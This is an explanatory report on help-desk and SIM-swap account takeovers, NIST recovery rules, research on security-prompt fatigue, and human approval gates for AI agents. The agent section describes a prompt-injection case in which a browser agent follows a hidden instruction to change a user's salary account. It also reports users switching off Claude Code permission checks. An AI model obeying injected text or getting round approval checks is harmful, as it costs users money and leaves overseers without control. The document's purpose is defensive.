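Suppose an employee logs in with a password and an app on her phone. A caller uses her name:

1. The caller tells the help desk that he has a new phone and can't log in.
2. The agent finds the account and asks identity questions, such as the employee number or the manager's name.
3. The agent sets a temporary password and reads it out.
4. The agent removes the old phone from the account, because the login would otherwise keep asking for it.
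5. The caller logs in with the temporary password. The login server finds no second factor and offers to register one.
6. The caller registers his own phone, and from then on he passes every two-factor check as the employee.

The identity questions in step 2 are the weakest point. They ask for facts that colleagues know and that data leaks and social media often reveal. Google researchers reported in 2015 that an attacker with one guess had about a 20% chance of naming an English-speaking user's favourite food. They also found that 40% of English-speaking users in the US could not recall their own answers when they needed them.

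A familiar voice is also weak evidence of a caller's identity, since software can now imitate one from a recording. Most help-desk agents have never spoken to the employee, so an impostor seldom needs to imitate the employee's voice.

Step 3 adds a second weakness, because the agent gives the new password to the caller, whose identity is in doubt. If the agent sent it to the employee's manager instead, an impostor would also have to deceive the manager.

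The most detailed official description of these calls is the FBI's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory written with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies in Canada, Australia and Britain, and updated on 29 July 2025. Scattered Spider is a loose criminal group that targets large companies and the contractors who run their help desks. According to the update, its members first call to learn what the help desk requires for a password reset. They then call employees and help desks to collect those details about one person, and add what they find on social media and in leaked databases. Finally, they ask the help desk to reset the password or move the employee's second factor to a device they control.

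Once inside, the attackers register their own authenticators. They also read the company's chat and email for signs that anyone has noticed them, and often join the calls where staff discuss how to respond. A company that suspects such an intrusion therefore needs a way for staff to communicate without using company accounts.

The request can be quick. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a case in which the same group changed an account's password within minutes and later had the second factor reset.

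### SIM swaps and emailed links

In a SIM swap, an attacker persuades a mobile phone company to move the victim's number to the attacker's SIM card. The victim's phone loses service, and the attacker receives the victim's calls and text messages, including login and password-reset codes. This is also an attack on a help desk, but the phone company runs it, so neither the victim nor the service the victim logs in to controls the identity check.

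In January 2024 an attacker took over the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and posted a false announcement about Bitcoin funds. According to the SEC, he used an apparent SIM swap to gain control of the phone number linked to the account, then used the number to reset the password. X had turned off the account's second factor in July 2023 at the request of SEC staff who were having trouble logging in, and it stayed off until after the attack.

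Many websites recover accounts by emailing a link that lets the recipient choose a new password. Anyone who can read the mailbox can reset every account that relies on it, so the mailbox needs a login at least as strong as the most valuable account's. If a bank accepted an emailed link alone for account recovery, a customer's passkey would protect her money no better than her email password does.

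### What the court and company records establish

In September 2023 attackers disrupted the casino and hotel company MGM Resorts. In October the company told US regulators that the attack had cut its September earnings by about $100 million, and that it had spent less than $10 million on one-time costs such as consultants and lawyers. MGM's filing doesn't describe how the attackers got in, and the popular account that they did it with a ten-minute call to the help desk comes from a social media post about the criminals. Caesars Entertainment, another casino company attacked around the same time, said in its own filing that the attackers had used social engineering (deceiving people rather than breaking software) on an outside IT support company.

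The Clorox case is the most detailed, but most of the details are allegations. Clorox sued its help-desk contractor, Cognizant, in July 2025 over an attack in August 2023. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* summarises the complaint, which includes transcripts of recorded calls. Clorox says that on 11 August a caller asked for a password reset for an employee's account with Okta, a login provider. The agent asked him to connect to the company's private network first, and reset both passwords when he said he didn't have that one either. The caller then said his Microsoft second factor wasn't working, and the agent reset that too.

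In further calls that day, the attacker allegedly got the help desk to reset the Microsoft factor and the Okta login a second time and to add a new phone number for text-message codes. The attacker used that access to find an employee in IT security and repeated the method on that person's account, which had greater privileges. Clorox says it noticed the intrusion after three hours but still had to take its systems offline and process orders by hand.

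Clorox alleges that the agents never verified the caller and never sent the emails that should have alerted the employee and the employee's manager. Clorox's procedure told agents to use a verification tool called MyID and, if that was unavailable, to ask for the manager's name and the account's username. An attacker who had studied the company could probably have answered both fallback questions.

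Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes a commentator who wanted to see the full transcripts before judging what happened. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a California judge dismissed the claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit go ahead. The judge did not decide whether the remaining claims are true.

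Clorox puts its damages from the attack at $380 million. About $50 million of that is for the clean-up, and the rest is from products it could not ship. The company has also reported $100 million in insurance payments.

Marks & Spencer, the British retailer, has described its attack in less detail. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs that intruders got in on 17 April 2025 through "sophisticated impersonation", according to the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). M&S noticed them on 19 April. Norman said they had posed as a particular person and had that person's details, and that a third party, which he didn't name, was also involved. He did not say that a help desk had reset a password.

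Norman estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance. M&S stopped taking online clothing orders for seven weeks, according to Retail Gazette's *Marks & Spencer expects return to profit growth after cyber attack* (2026). Marks & Spencer's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) reports that adjusted profit before tax fell from £881.1 million to £671.4 million. The lower figure includes £100 million of insurance money, without which the fall would have been about £310 million. This is close to Norman's estimate, although other things also affected the year's trading. M&S separately recorded another £131.3 million of costs from the attack.

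| Company | Who describes the entry | What it shows | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGM Resorts, 2023 | Nobody, in the company's filing | Method not officially established | About $100 million in lost earnings |
| Clorox, 2023 | Clorox, in its complaint | Help-desk resets without checks, if the court accepts the claims | $380 million claimed |
| Marks & Spencer, 2025 | Its chairman, to Parliament | Impersonation involving a third party | £300 million estimated before insurance |

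These sums cover the whole attack, so they also depend on how easily the intruders moved between systems and how long the company took to rebuild them. A better reset procedure would have blocked one way in, but the attackers might have found another.

### NIST's recovery rules

Temoshok and colleagues recognise four ways to recover an account:

| Method | How it works | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
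| Saved recovery code | The user keeps a code offline, for example on paper | At least 64 random bits, and the service replaces it after one use |
| Issued recovery code | The service sends a code to an address that it has already verified | At least six digits, valid for 10 minutes by text message or voice, 24 hours by email and 21 days by post within the contiguous US |
| Recovery contact | The service sends the code to a trusted person, who passes it on | Up to 24 hours longer than an issued code |
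| Repeated identity proofing | The user proves her real-life identity again | Only for accounts whose holder has proved it before |

One recovery code is enough for an account that can reach only AAL1. An account that can reach AAL2 requires two recovery codes obtained by different methods, one code plus an authenticator the user still has, or repeated identity proofing. A thief who receives the victim's text messages after a SIM swap would therefore also need something else to recover an AAL2 account, such as a recovery code the victim saved on paper.

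The recovery rules for AAL3 accounts are the same as for AAL2, unless the holder originally proved her identity in an attended, on-site session. In that case, the service must compare her with the biometric recorded then. AAL3 login requires a phishing-resistant key, but holders of other AAL3 accounts can recover them with a saved code and an emailed code, and an attacker could collect both through a fake page. An organisation that relies on hardware keys for its administrators should require more than NIST's minimum for recovery.

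The standard by Temoshok and colleagues does not list the help desk as an account recovery method, but it allows unlisted methods, including a conversation with an agent, if the service has analysed the risk and documented its decision. A company that lets an agent reset a second factor after two questions would struggle to justify that in writing, given what the standard requires of the listed methods.

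Every recovery must also trigger a notification, with instructions for a user who did not request it. The service must support at least two notification addresses and send the message to all of them except postal addresses. It must also send a letter for a recovery at AAL3, or if the only other address on file is the one that received the recovery code, because an attacker who received the code there could also delete the warning. The message should go out automatically, since an agent who has just been deceived may forget to send it.

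### Callbacks, managers and video

With a callback, the agent hangs up and calls the employee on a number the company already has. This takes a few minutes and stops a caller who has only the employee's personal details. It doesn't stop a SIM swap, and it fails if the attacker has already had the number changed, as Clorox alleges happened. The number should come from the personnel records, and the agent shouldn't use it if it changed recently. The bigger practical problem is that many people call because they have lost the phone the agent would ring.

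A manager can confirm the caller's identity. The help desk agent contacts the manager through the company directory, and the manager speaks to the employee before approving the reset. Asking the caller for the manager's name is weaker because an attacker can look it up. Confirmation takes two people's time, and someone has to cover nights and holidays. An attacker can also call the manager first and pose as the employee, so the manager should contact the employee independently, ideally in person.

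In a video check, the agent compares the caller's face with the photo in the personnel file. This helps staff who work remotely, but the caller controls the camera, as in any remote face check. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the apparent colleagues were deepfakes. A video check is better than identity questions but too weak to be the only check for an administrator, who should collect a new key in person or from a trusted colleague who can identify her.

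The cheapest measure is to make recovery calls unnecessary. Temoshok and colleagues recommend that services encourage users to keep at least two means of authentication. An employee with a spare security key at home can log in with it and register a replacement for a lost one herself. A spare key costs a few tens of dollars. When employees have spares, the help desk can treat a request from somebody with no working authenticator as unusual.

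### Enrolling and removing a factor

Enrolling a new authenticator needs a step-up check more than any other operation, because it undermines every later check. Suppose the payroll service lets anyone with an open session add a security key. A thief with a stolen session can't change the salary account, which requires a fresh security-key login, so he first adds his own key. He then logs in with it, which meets the payroll API's requirement. He also keeps his access after the session ends and the password is changed. A fraudulent payment, by comparison, is a single loss that the bank may be able to reverse.

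Before a user adds an authenticator, Temoshok and colleagues require a login at the highest level the account can currently reach or the highest level at which the new authenticator will be used, whichever is lower. Someone adding a key for use at AAL2 must therefore log in at AAL2 first, if the account already supports it.

Removing a factor is just as dangerous when it leaves only a password, as the SEC's case shows. But people need to report a stolen phone quickly, and that phone may be the factor they would normally use to authenticate. Reporting can be both quick and safe if it suspends the phone without weakening the login. A false report then locks the user out for a while but doesn't let anyone in. Temoshok and colleagues accept a single factor for such a report, and consider failing to cancel a compromised authenticator usually worse than cancelling a good one by mistake.

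A waiting period limits the damage when a recovery check lets an impostor through. The service accepts a newly enrolled authenticator for login immediately, but for sensitive operations only after, say, 24 hours. If an employee recovers her account at 10:00 on Monday, she can read her payslips immediately but can't change the bank account her salary is paid into until 10:00 on Tuesday. The service also notifies her at every address it has for her, so if the recovery was fraudulent, she has a day to stop the attacker from redirecting her salary.

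The login server has to enforce the waiting period for a new authenticator, because an API that receives only an access token can't determine the authenticator's age. The server can record when each authenticator was enrolled and withhold the `acr` value required for sensitive operations until the period has passed. Until then, the new authenticator must not be able to approve another enrolment or change the notification addresses. An enrolment that the user approves with an existing phishing-resistant key can skip the wait, because that approval is good evidence that she is the account holder.

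NIST sets no such waiting period after enrolment, but other institutions have imposed delays. In January 2022, after phishers had stolen millions of dollars from bank customers, Singapore's central bank and banking association told retail banks to wait at least 12 hours before activating a new software token on a phone. Apple's Stolen Device Protection, introduced in 2024, requires iPhone owners who are away from familiar places to wait an hour and pass a second face or fingerprint check before changing their account password.

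The right length for the wait depends on how quickly someone notices the intruder. Clorox says it found its intruder after three hours, so a 24-hour wait would still have been in effect. M&S took two days, so it would have needed a longer one. During the wait, either intruder could still have used everyday access to read documents and write to colleagues.

A recovery process with a waiting period must also define who may cancel a recovery. If the old phone can be used to cancel, a thief who has it can keep the owner out of the account indefinitely. A safer rule is to freeze sensitive operations when either side objects, until a person has checked the identity of both.

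### People who are locked out

All of these measures also hinder honest users. About 3% of users who faced Google's login challenges did not get in within a week, and recovery checks are usually stricter.

An employer can usually bear the cost of a strict reset procedure. If a company receives 500 genuine reset requests a year and the procedure delays 10% of them by half a working day, at $200 each, the delays cost $10,000 a year. Clorox says its clean-up alone cost $49 million, so the procedure would pay for itself if it prevented one such attack in 4,900 years, or one $1 million loss in a century. Even if the delays cost ten times as much, the strict procedure is the better choice. A hospital or power station, where half a day without access could endanger people, needs a faster route, such as a second administrator on duty who can act in the employee's place.

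A public website has no personnel file or manager to confirm a user's identity, and often no office the user can visit. IDPro, an association of identity professionals, gives the example of Reddit, where a user who has lost the password, the backup codes and all registered devices permanently loses the account. That may be acceptable for a discussion forum, but being permanently locked out of a mailbox that holds family photos and can be used to reset all the user's other accounts may do the user more harm than a small risk of takeover.

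Such a service can slow recovery instead of refusing it. A user who has lost every way to sign in could start a recovery, wait two weeks while the service sends repeated warnings to every address on file, and get the account back if nobody objects. An owner who still uses the account would probably see a warning in that time. The method works badly for abandoned accounts and for people who are ill or travelling, and some users can't manage two weeks without their email. Registering a second authenticator when opening the account avoids most of these cases.

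## What repeated prompts do to people

An employee may go through account recovery perhaps once a year, but login prompts can interrupt her many times a day, and the repetition changes how she responds. Fatigue means giving up effort, for example when she stops reading work email in the evening because logging in is too much trouble. Habituation is a weaker response to a repeated stimulus, so she still answers every prompt but takes in less of what is on it. A workaround bypasses the control to get work done, for example when colleagues share one password and tape it to the screen.

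Fatigue, workarounds and inattention to prompts need different remedies. A faster login reduces fatigue and removes a motive for workarounds, but it does not make users read the prompts. Changing a prompt's appearance may hold their attention but annoy them more.

### A day of logins at NIST

Steves, Chisnell and colleagues (2014), in *Authentication Diary Study*, asked 25 volunteers at NIST to record every authentication over 24 hours, including badge checks at the gate, and interviewed 22 of them. The 23 usable diaries recorded 528 authentications, an average of 23 per person, with a range from 4 to 40. Problems occurred in 48 of them (9.1%), and half of these were typing mistakes. *The Great Authentication Fatigue* (Sasse, Steves and colleagues, 2014) summarises the same study.

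Sasse and colleagues calculated that typing a username and a password that met the agency's rules takes about 10 seconds, so 23 logins a day would take less than four minutes. Participants complained more about the interruption than the time. One described leaving the computer to fetch a token that generates login codes, getting into a conversation in the hallway, and coming back with only a vague idea of the message that had seemed clear before.

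Participants also resented the automatic lock after 15 minutes without input. One kept clicking "check mail" to keep the session from timing out. Others joked about installing software that moves the mouse, which would leave a computer unlocked while its owner was away.

Some participants responded by working less. They refused agency laptops because the encrypted disk required an extra login, so colleagues could not reach them on business trips. Others put off small tasks at home until they had enough work to justify fetching the token.

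The participants were volunteers from one agency, and 13 of the 23 were researchers with a computer science background. People who dislike logging in may also have been more likely to volunteer. The study had no comparison group with fewer logins, so it shows what people found burdensome but not how much they would gain from logging in less often.

A second NIST project found fatigue without looking for it. *Security Fatigue* (Stanton, Theofanos and colleagues, 2016) drew on interviews with 40 computer users. In a NIST post quoted by CyberScoop, Theofanos said that the team noticed an "overwhelming feeling of weariness" throughout the data. *How 'Security Fatigue' Affects Our Choices Online* (McNeil, 2016) dates the interviews to January to March 2011, about five years before publication. The finding is more convincing because people raised the theme unprompted, not in answer to a leading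 question. But interviews do not measure behaviour, and neither NIST study tested whether tired people approve more fraudulent requests.

### How clinicians get around logins

Hospitals are a hard case because a delay can harm a patient. In *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (2015), Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers and interviewed 19 security and IT experts. They saw passwords on sticky notes throughout hospitals, and whole units sharing one password taped to a medical device.

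Some hospitals use proximity sensors to log people out when they walk away. Staff at one hospital defeated the sensors by putting foam cups over them. At another, the most junior member of a medical team had the job of pressing the space bar on everybody's keyboard to prevent timeouts.

One physician complained that a dictation system logged him out after five minutes and that logging back in took a minute. He estimated that he spent almost 1.5 hours of a 14-hour day on this, which would mean about 90 logins, or one every nine minutes.

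These workarounds can harm patients as well as security. Koppel and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors ordered medication for the wrong patient because a colleague had left another patient's record open. They also report a technician who used a physician's PIN to create fake reports. When several people use one login, the hospital loses the evidence a step-up check is supposed to provide about who did what.

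Koppel and colleagues document a variety of workarounds and the motives behind them, but did not count how often each workaround occurred. They call workarounds the norm, which is credible given how many sites they describe, but observers looking for evasion will also remember the striking cases. Most of the examples involve passwords and short timeouts, and a badge tap that takes a second might remove much of the motive for working around them.

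### The compliance budget and the cost of effort

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security rules. They concluded that employees weigh the benefits and drawbacks of complying. An employee will put only limited effort into security measures that don't help with her work, and the effort adds up across all the rules she has to follow. Beautement and colleagues call this limit the compliance budget, and an employee who reaches it no longer has the will to comply.

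Even a two-second prompt may use up some of people's willingness to follow other security rules. If a company makes its staff log in every hour, they might stop reporting suspicious emails.

In a 2009 paper on the "rational rejection" of security advice, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research made the economic argument that people who ignore such advice are often behaving sensibly, because the effort of following it outweighs the harm it would prevent. He returned to the subject of asking users for ever more effort in *More is Not the Answer* (2014).

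Suppose a company with 1,000 employees introduces a prompt that takes each of them 30 seconds a day. Over 250 working days, that is about two hours per employee and 2,083 hours in total. At $50 an hour, the prompt costs about $104,000 a year, so it is worth having only if it prevents more than that in losses. A prompt that repeats the morning's login would be unlikely to do so.

One reply is that losses are rare but large. The $49 million that Clorox says it spent on its clean-up would pay for this prompt for 470 years. Also, the employee makes the effort while her employer pays for most of a breach, so ignoring the prompt may be rational for her but bad for the company.

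*Comply or die is dead*, a follow-up to the compliance budget research, draws on interviews with 126 employees. It finds that people break rules mainly because the rules conflict with productive work, and it argues against punishing people who don't comply in modern companies.

The budget is also hard to test. Steves and colleagues, who use the concept, acknowledge that users can't quantify their own budgets. A manager therefore can't measure how much of an employee's budget is left, and almost any refusal can be explained afterwards as an exhausted budget. The concept is a useful reminder to count the total burden, but it doesn't predict how many prompts are too many.

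Nor does it explain habituation. An employee with plenty of goodwill left may still fail to notice what a prompt says.

### How quickly people stop seeing a warning

A 2015 study used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates activity in different parts of the brain from changes in blood flow, while people looked at security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015).

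In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues studied how people respond to repeated warnings over five consecutive days. They scanned the brains of 15 people for half an hour a day and tracked their eye movements while they looked at 260 images, including 160 presentations of warnings. The average number of times their eyes paused on an image fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline.

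People lying in a scanner have no reason to obey a warning, so Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment with students. For three weeks, participants installed and reviewed three phone apps each weekday from an app store the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store displayed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told participants to reject any app requesting one of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card, and tested them on the list beforehand. Participants could lose their course credit if they accepted too many such apps.

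The analysis covers the 102 students who took part on at least seven days. They saw 7,248 permission warnings, of which 2,695 included a forbidden permission. One group always saw the same design, while the other saw warnings whose appearance, such as colour or animation, changed each time.

| Warning design | Forbidden apps rejected at the start | Rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
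| Changing | 87% | 76% |

Their statistical model estimates that each additional warning reduced the odds of rejecting a forbidden app by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing one. The average student saw about 71 warnings. Starting from a rejection rate of 87%, or odds of 6.7 to 1, the model predicts that this many warnings would lower the rate to about 50% with the fixed design and 74% with the changing one, close to the observed rates.

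This experiment is the strongest evidence on habituation here because it measured everyday decisions over several weeks. But it tested app permissions, not logins, and the participants were students with an average age of 22. It may also understate the problem, because the students should have acted on more than a third of the warnings, whereas an employee may go years without seeing a hostile login prompt.

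### One hostile prompt in 5,000

An employee who receives 20 prompts every working day will see 5,000 in a year of 250 working days. If one of them is hostile, approving every prompt is correct 4,999 times, or 99.98% of the time. She will learn from experience that approving is safe, and she may never find out about the exception.

Suppose the company removes 4,800 harmless prompts and keeps the hostile one, and that reading a prompt properly takes 10 seconds. For the last two rows of the table, suppose also that she questions 1% of harmless prompts by mistake and has a 50% chance of questioning the hostile one.

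| | 5,000 prompts a year | 200 prompts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per working day | 20 | 0.8 |
| How often approving is the right answer | 99.98% | 99.5% |
| Time to read every prompt | 13.9 hours | 33 minutes |
| Harmless prompts questioned | 50 | 2 |
| Chance that a questioned prompt is hostile | 1% | 20% |

With 200 prompts, approving everything is still right 99.5% of the time, so the reason for the habit remains. But cutting the number of prompts makes it practical for her to read each one carefully. It also makes her suspicions more useful, because a security team that receives 50 false alarms from each employee will soon stop investigating them, but it can follow up a report that has a one in five chance of being real.

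Accuracy is also the wrong measure when some errors cost far more than others. If approving the hostile prompt would cost the company $100,000, a habit of approving every prompt would be right 99.98% of the time and still cost $100,000 that year. At $50 an hour, reading all 5,000 prompts would cost about $700, and reading 200 would cost about $28.

The calculation assumes that the company keeps the hostile prompt. If it removed 4,800 prompts at random, the hostile request would have a 96% chance of going through without a prompt. The calculation also assumes a fixed number of hostile prompts, but in prompt bombing an attacker triggers one after another.

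### Permission prompts in AI coding tools

In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, frequently asks programmers for permission to run commands on their computers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither post explains how the company counted, so the difference may not be a trend.

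A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. If only one command in 5,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.98% of all commands, a higher rate than these users had. Measuring carelessness requires knowing how many dangerous commands people approve.

Anthropic tested how people respond to repeated permission prompts by having 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that Anthropic offers in place of the prompts blocked 89% of the same commands.

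The sample is large enough that chance would shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points, but the study's design raises larger doubts. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have been more careless than a programmer with access to a company's live database. But they also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

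The fall from 17% to 5% looks like the effect of repetition, but Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. The company also published these results to justify replacing the prompts with its own product, and an independent replication would make them more convincing.

Users had also found ways to avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% had either used a mode that turns off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The tool offers these options, so the workarounds are permitted, but they bypass the safeguard just as a foam cup over a sensor does.

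Users responded differently when Claude Code asked them to approve a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Some rejections were probably requests for changes rather than signs of suspicion, so the figure doesn't measure vigilance. But it suggests that people engage with a question when they have an opinion about the answer.

None of these figures measures step-up authentication. Approving a command in Claude Code takes a key press and does not verify who pressed it. People may behave differently when a bank asks for a passkey before a payment, because such requests are far less frequent and involve their own money.

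### Which remedies have evidence

Only reducing the number of prompts addresses fatigue, habituation and workarounds together. In an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2014), which Vance and colleagues summarise, showing a message more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in it to a third. The overnight recovery in the brain scans also suggests that rare prompts get more attention than frequent ones.

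A service can reduce prompts safely only if enough hostile requests still trigger one. The Claude Code experiment gives a rough idea of how many is enough. If people catch 5% of hostile requests when prompts are frequent and 17% when they are rare, people catch more overall with rare prompts as long as more than 29% of hostile requests still trigger one, because 17% of 29% is about 5%. A short, fixed list of operations, such as adding a key or changing a payee, should cover much more than 29%. Hostile requests are harder to identify with a risk score if the attacker imitates the victim's device and network.

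Changing the appearance of prompts has the best direct evidence, from the students' app store, but that experiment lasted only three weeks. It also could not reveal a drawback for login prompts. Users recognise a genuine prompt partly by how it looks, so if that changes each time, a fake looks less out of place. Stanton and colleagues recommend consistent design, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *NIST Survey Suggests Online Users Suffer from Security Fatigue*. A compromise would be to keep the frame of the prompt constant and vary how it emphasises the details of the request.

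A prompt that requires an active response can't be answered with a reflexive tap. In a 2007 laboratory study by Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón, which Vance and colleagues also summarize, people ignored a warning less often in risky situations when its buttons appeared in random positions. Number matching applies the same idea to push prompts. Active responses take more effort per prompt, so they suit operations that a person performs a few times a month.

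Low-effort factors, such as a fingerprint, shorten each login, which reduces fatigue and the motive for workarounds. The closest evidence in the NIST study is for a password manager, which cut the calculated login time from 10 seconds to 4. But fingerprints don't work for everyone. One NIST participant had to put moisturiser on a finger before the reader would accept it. At a hospital that Koppel and colleagues describe, death certificates required a doctor's thumbprint, but the reader could read only one doctor's thumbs. With no usable alternative, that doctor signed every certificate, which made the record of who certified the deaths false.

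| Remedy | What it mainly reduces | Best evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer prompts through better triggers | Fatigue, habituation and workarounds | Online experiment on message frequency | A hostile request may no longer trigger a prompt |
| Changing appearance | Habituation | Three-week field experiment with 102 students | Fakes may be harder to recognise |
| Active response | Habituation | Laboratory study of randomised buttons | More effort, and a caller can dictate the response |
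| Low-effort strong factor | Fatigue and workarounds | Calculated login times | Does not make anyone read the prompt |

### Whether the easiest gesture becomes the most automatic

Touching a fingerprint sensor takes so little thought that it could become the most automatic response of all. Many people unlock their phones this way throughout the day. If a bank uses the same touch to approve a €4,800 payment, only a few words on the screen are different. Vance and colleagues explain habituation by proposing that people unconsciously compare each new warning with a memory of earlier ones and pay less attention when the two match. A system dialog that looks the same in every app fits that description well.

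A more laborious approval gesture doesn't necessarily make people read the prompt. Someone who types the same six-digit PIN every day can do it without looking at the payee. Some NIST participants found after logging in that they had forgotten what they meant to do, because recalling and typing the password had taken attention away from the task. None of the experiments by Vance and colleagues compared a fingerprint with a typed PIN, so whether the easier gesture leads to more careless approvals is still unknown.

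Effort is more useful when it goes into checking what is being approved. For a large payment to a new payee, a bank could ask the customer to type the last four digits of the account number from the invoice and then touch the sensor. If malware had replaced the account number, the digits she typed would almost certainly not match, and the bank could stop the payment even if she never read the prompt. For a small payment to a familiar payee, the touch alone is enough, because the loss from a careless approval is limited.

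## Putting a human gate in front of an AI agent's actions

Step-up checks treat a recent login as evidence of who is making a request. If the payroll employee touched her security key three minutes ago and her browser now submits a new salary account, the service assumes she made the change. When an AI agent is working in her session, the agent may have made the request even though she logged in.

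### What an agent inherits

Suppose the employee asks a browser agent to collect her payslips and fill in a tax form. At 09:48 she touches her security key to open the tax section, and her new access token records that login. At 09:51 the agent opens a message in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to replace her bank account number. Planting commands in text that an agent reads is called prompt injection. The agent follows the instruction, the payroll API accepts the change because the security-key login is only three minutes old, and the attacker receives her next salary.

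The same check also blocks legitimate work. If an agent matches invoices at 03:00, nobody is there to answer a request for a fresh login. The company can wake somebody, let the job fail or, most easily, exempt the agent from the check.

Agent sessions also last longer than a person's. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), from a company that sells login software, notes that an agent can stay connected for days by renewing its tokens, while the recorded login time remains that of the original sign-in. A job that pauses in the evening and resumes the next morning is then acting on the previous day's login. An API will accept that job's requests unless it checks the login's age as well as permissions.

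Many agents never log in. Ganesan explains in *Agent Authenticator* (2026) that coding agents usually take whatever credentials they find on the developer's machine, such as SSH keys and cloud passwords. He cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools. Of these, 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. A fixed key carries no login time, so a service that receives one can't tell how recently a person was present.

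### npm's exemption for automation

The npm registry, which GitHub runs, distributes packages that JavaScript programmers build into their software. Its rules are an example of how an exemption for unattended programs can defeat the protection of a second factor, and of how long it takes to withdraw such an exemption.

In October 2020, GitHub (2020) introduced automation tokens, which let build servers publish packages without a one-time passcode. Nobody sits at a build server to type a code, and some maintainers had avoided two-factor authentication for that reason. Maintainers could still require a passcode for every release of a package.

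On 14 September 2025, GitHub learned of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm. It stole tokens from developers' machines and used them to publish infected versions of the packages those developers maintained. The worm couldn't answer a passcode prompt, so it depended on tokens that could publish without one. GitHub removed more than 500 packages. The US cybersecurity agency CISA urged phishing-resistant login on all developer accounts in its alert, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). This makes the first account harder to take over, but it doesn't stop anyone who already holds a token exempt from the login.

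GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) promised tokens that expire after seven days and no more bypassing of the second factor for publishing from a developer's own machine. The rules then changed in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | New tokens that can publish require a second factor unless their creator selects "Bypass 2FA", and they last at most 90 days |
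| December 2025 | GitHub revokes all older "classic" tokens, and a login from the command line lasts two hours |
| May 2026 | Maintainers can choose staged publishing, which holds a release until a person approves it |
| July 2026 | Bypass tokens can no longer create tokens, add maintainers or change who may publish |
| September 2026 | Automated workflows can stage releases by default, and maintainers must opt in to direct publishing |
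| January 2027 (planned) | Bypass tokens can no longer publish directly |

Like a shorter session, the 90-day limit does little against a worm, which needs only minutes.

Staged publishing works better because the build server uploads the release to a queue and a maintainer approves it later with a second factor. Uploading to the queue needs no second factor and works with any type of token, so build servers run as before (InfoQ, 2026). GitHub recommends combining this with trusted publishing, in which the build service proves its identity to npm with a short-lived credential, so there is no stored token to steal. A workflow limited to staging can't release anything, even if an attacker controls it.

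The maintainer still has to know what she is approving. If an attacker has added malware to the build, the release looks like the version she expected. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), the approval button stays disabled until a malware scan finishes, which helps against malware the scanner recognises.

As of late 2026, staging is still optional, and a thief can still use a stolen bypass token to publish to packages that accept it. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) announced the July change, which stopped a worse abuse, in which a thief could use one leaked token to create others and keep access.

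An AI agent that prepares software releases fits the staging rule well. It can build, test and upload a release at any hour, but the release isn't published until a person approves it.

### One production database change, from request to record

The same separation works for other operations. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to speed up its order pages, and the agent proposes to delete old cancelled orders from the live database:

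```
{"tool":"run_sql","database":"shop-production",
 "statement":"DELETE FROM orders WHERE status='cancelled'
              AND created < '2024-01-01'"}
```

1. **Request.** The agent sends this call to a gateway, a separate program that holds the database password. The agent doesn't have the password.
2. **Policy decision.** The gateway's rules allow reading, and require approval for any deletion in production. The gateway counts the rows that match and finds 18,204.
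3. **Pause.** The gateway saves the statement, the database, the row count, a one-time number and an expiry time ten minutes away. It tells the agent that the request is pending.
4. **Request to a named person.** The gateway looks up the engineer on duty and has the login server contact her phone.
5. **Approval.** Her phone displays the statement, the database and the row count. She confirms with a passkey that checks her fingerprint and signs a hash of the saved record, as in the bank payment.
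6. **Execution.** The gateway checks the signature, the hash and the expiry, marks the approval as used and runs the statement. If the deletion affects more than 18,204 rows, the gateway undoes it, because the data has changed since she approved.
7. **Record.** The gateway saves the request, the rule it applied, the approver, the signature and the result.

If the engineer refuses or doesn't answer within ten minutes, nothing happens to the data. The gateway picks her from its own list, because an agent that could name its approver might name an account that an attacker controls.

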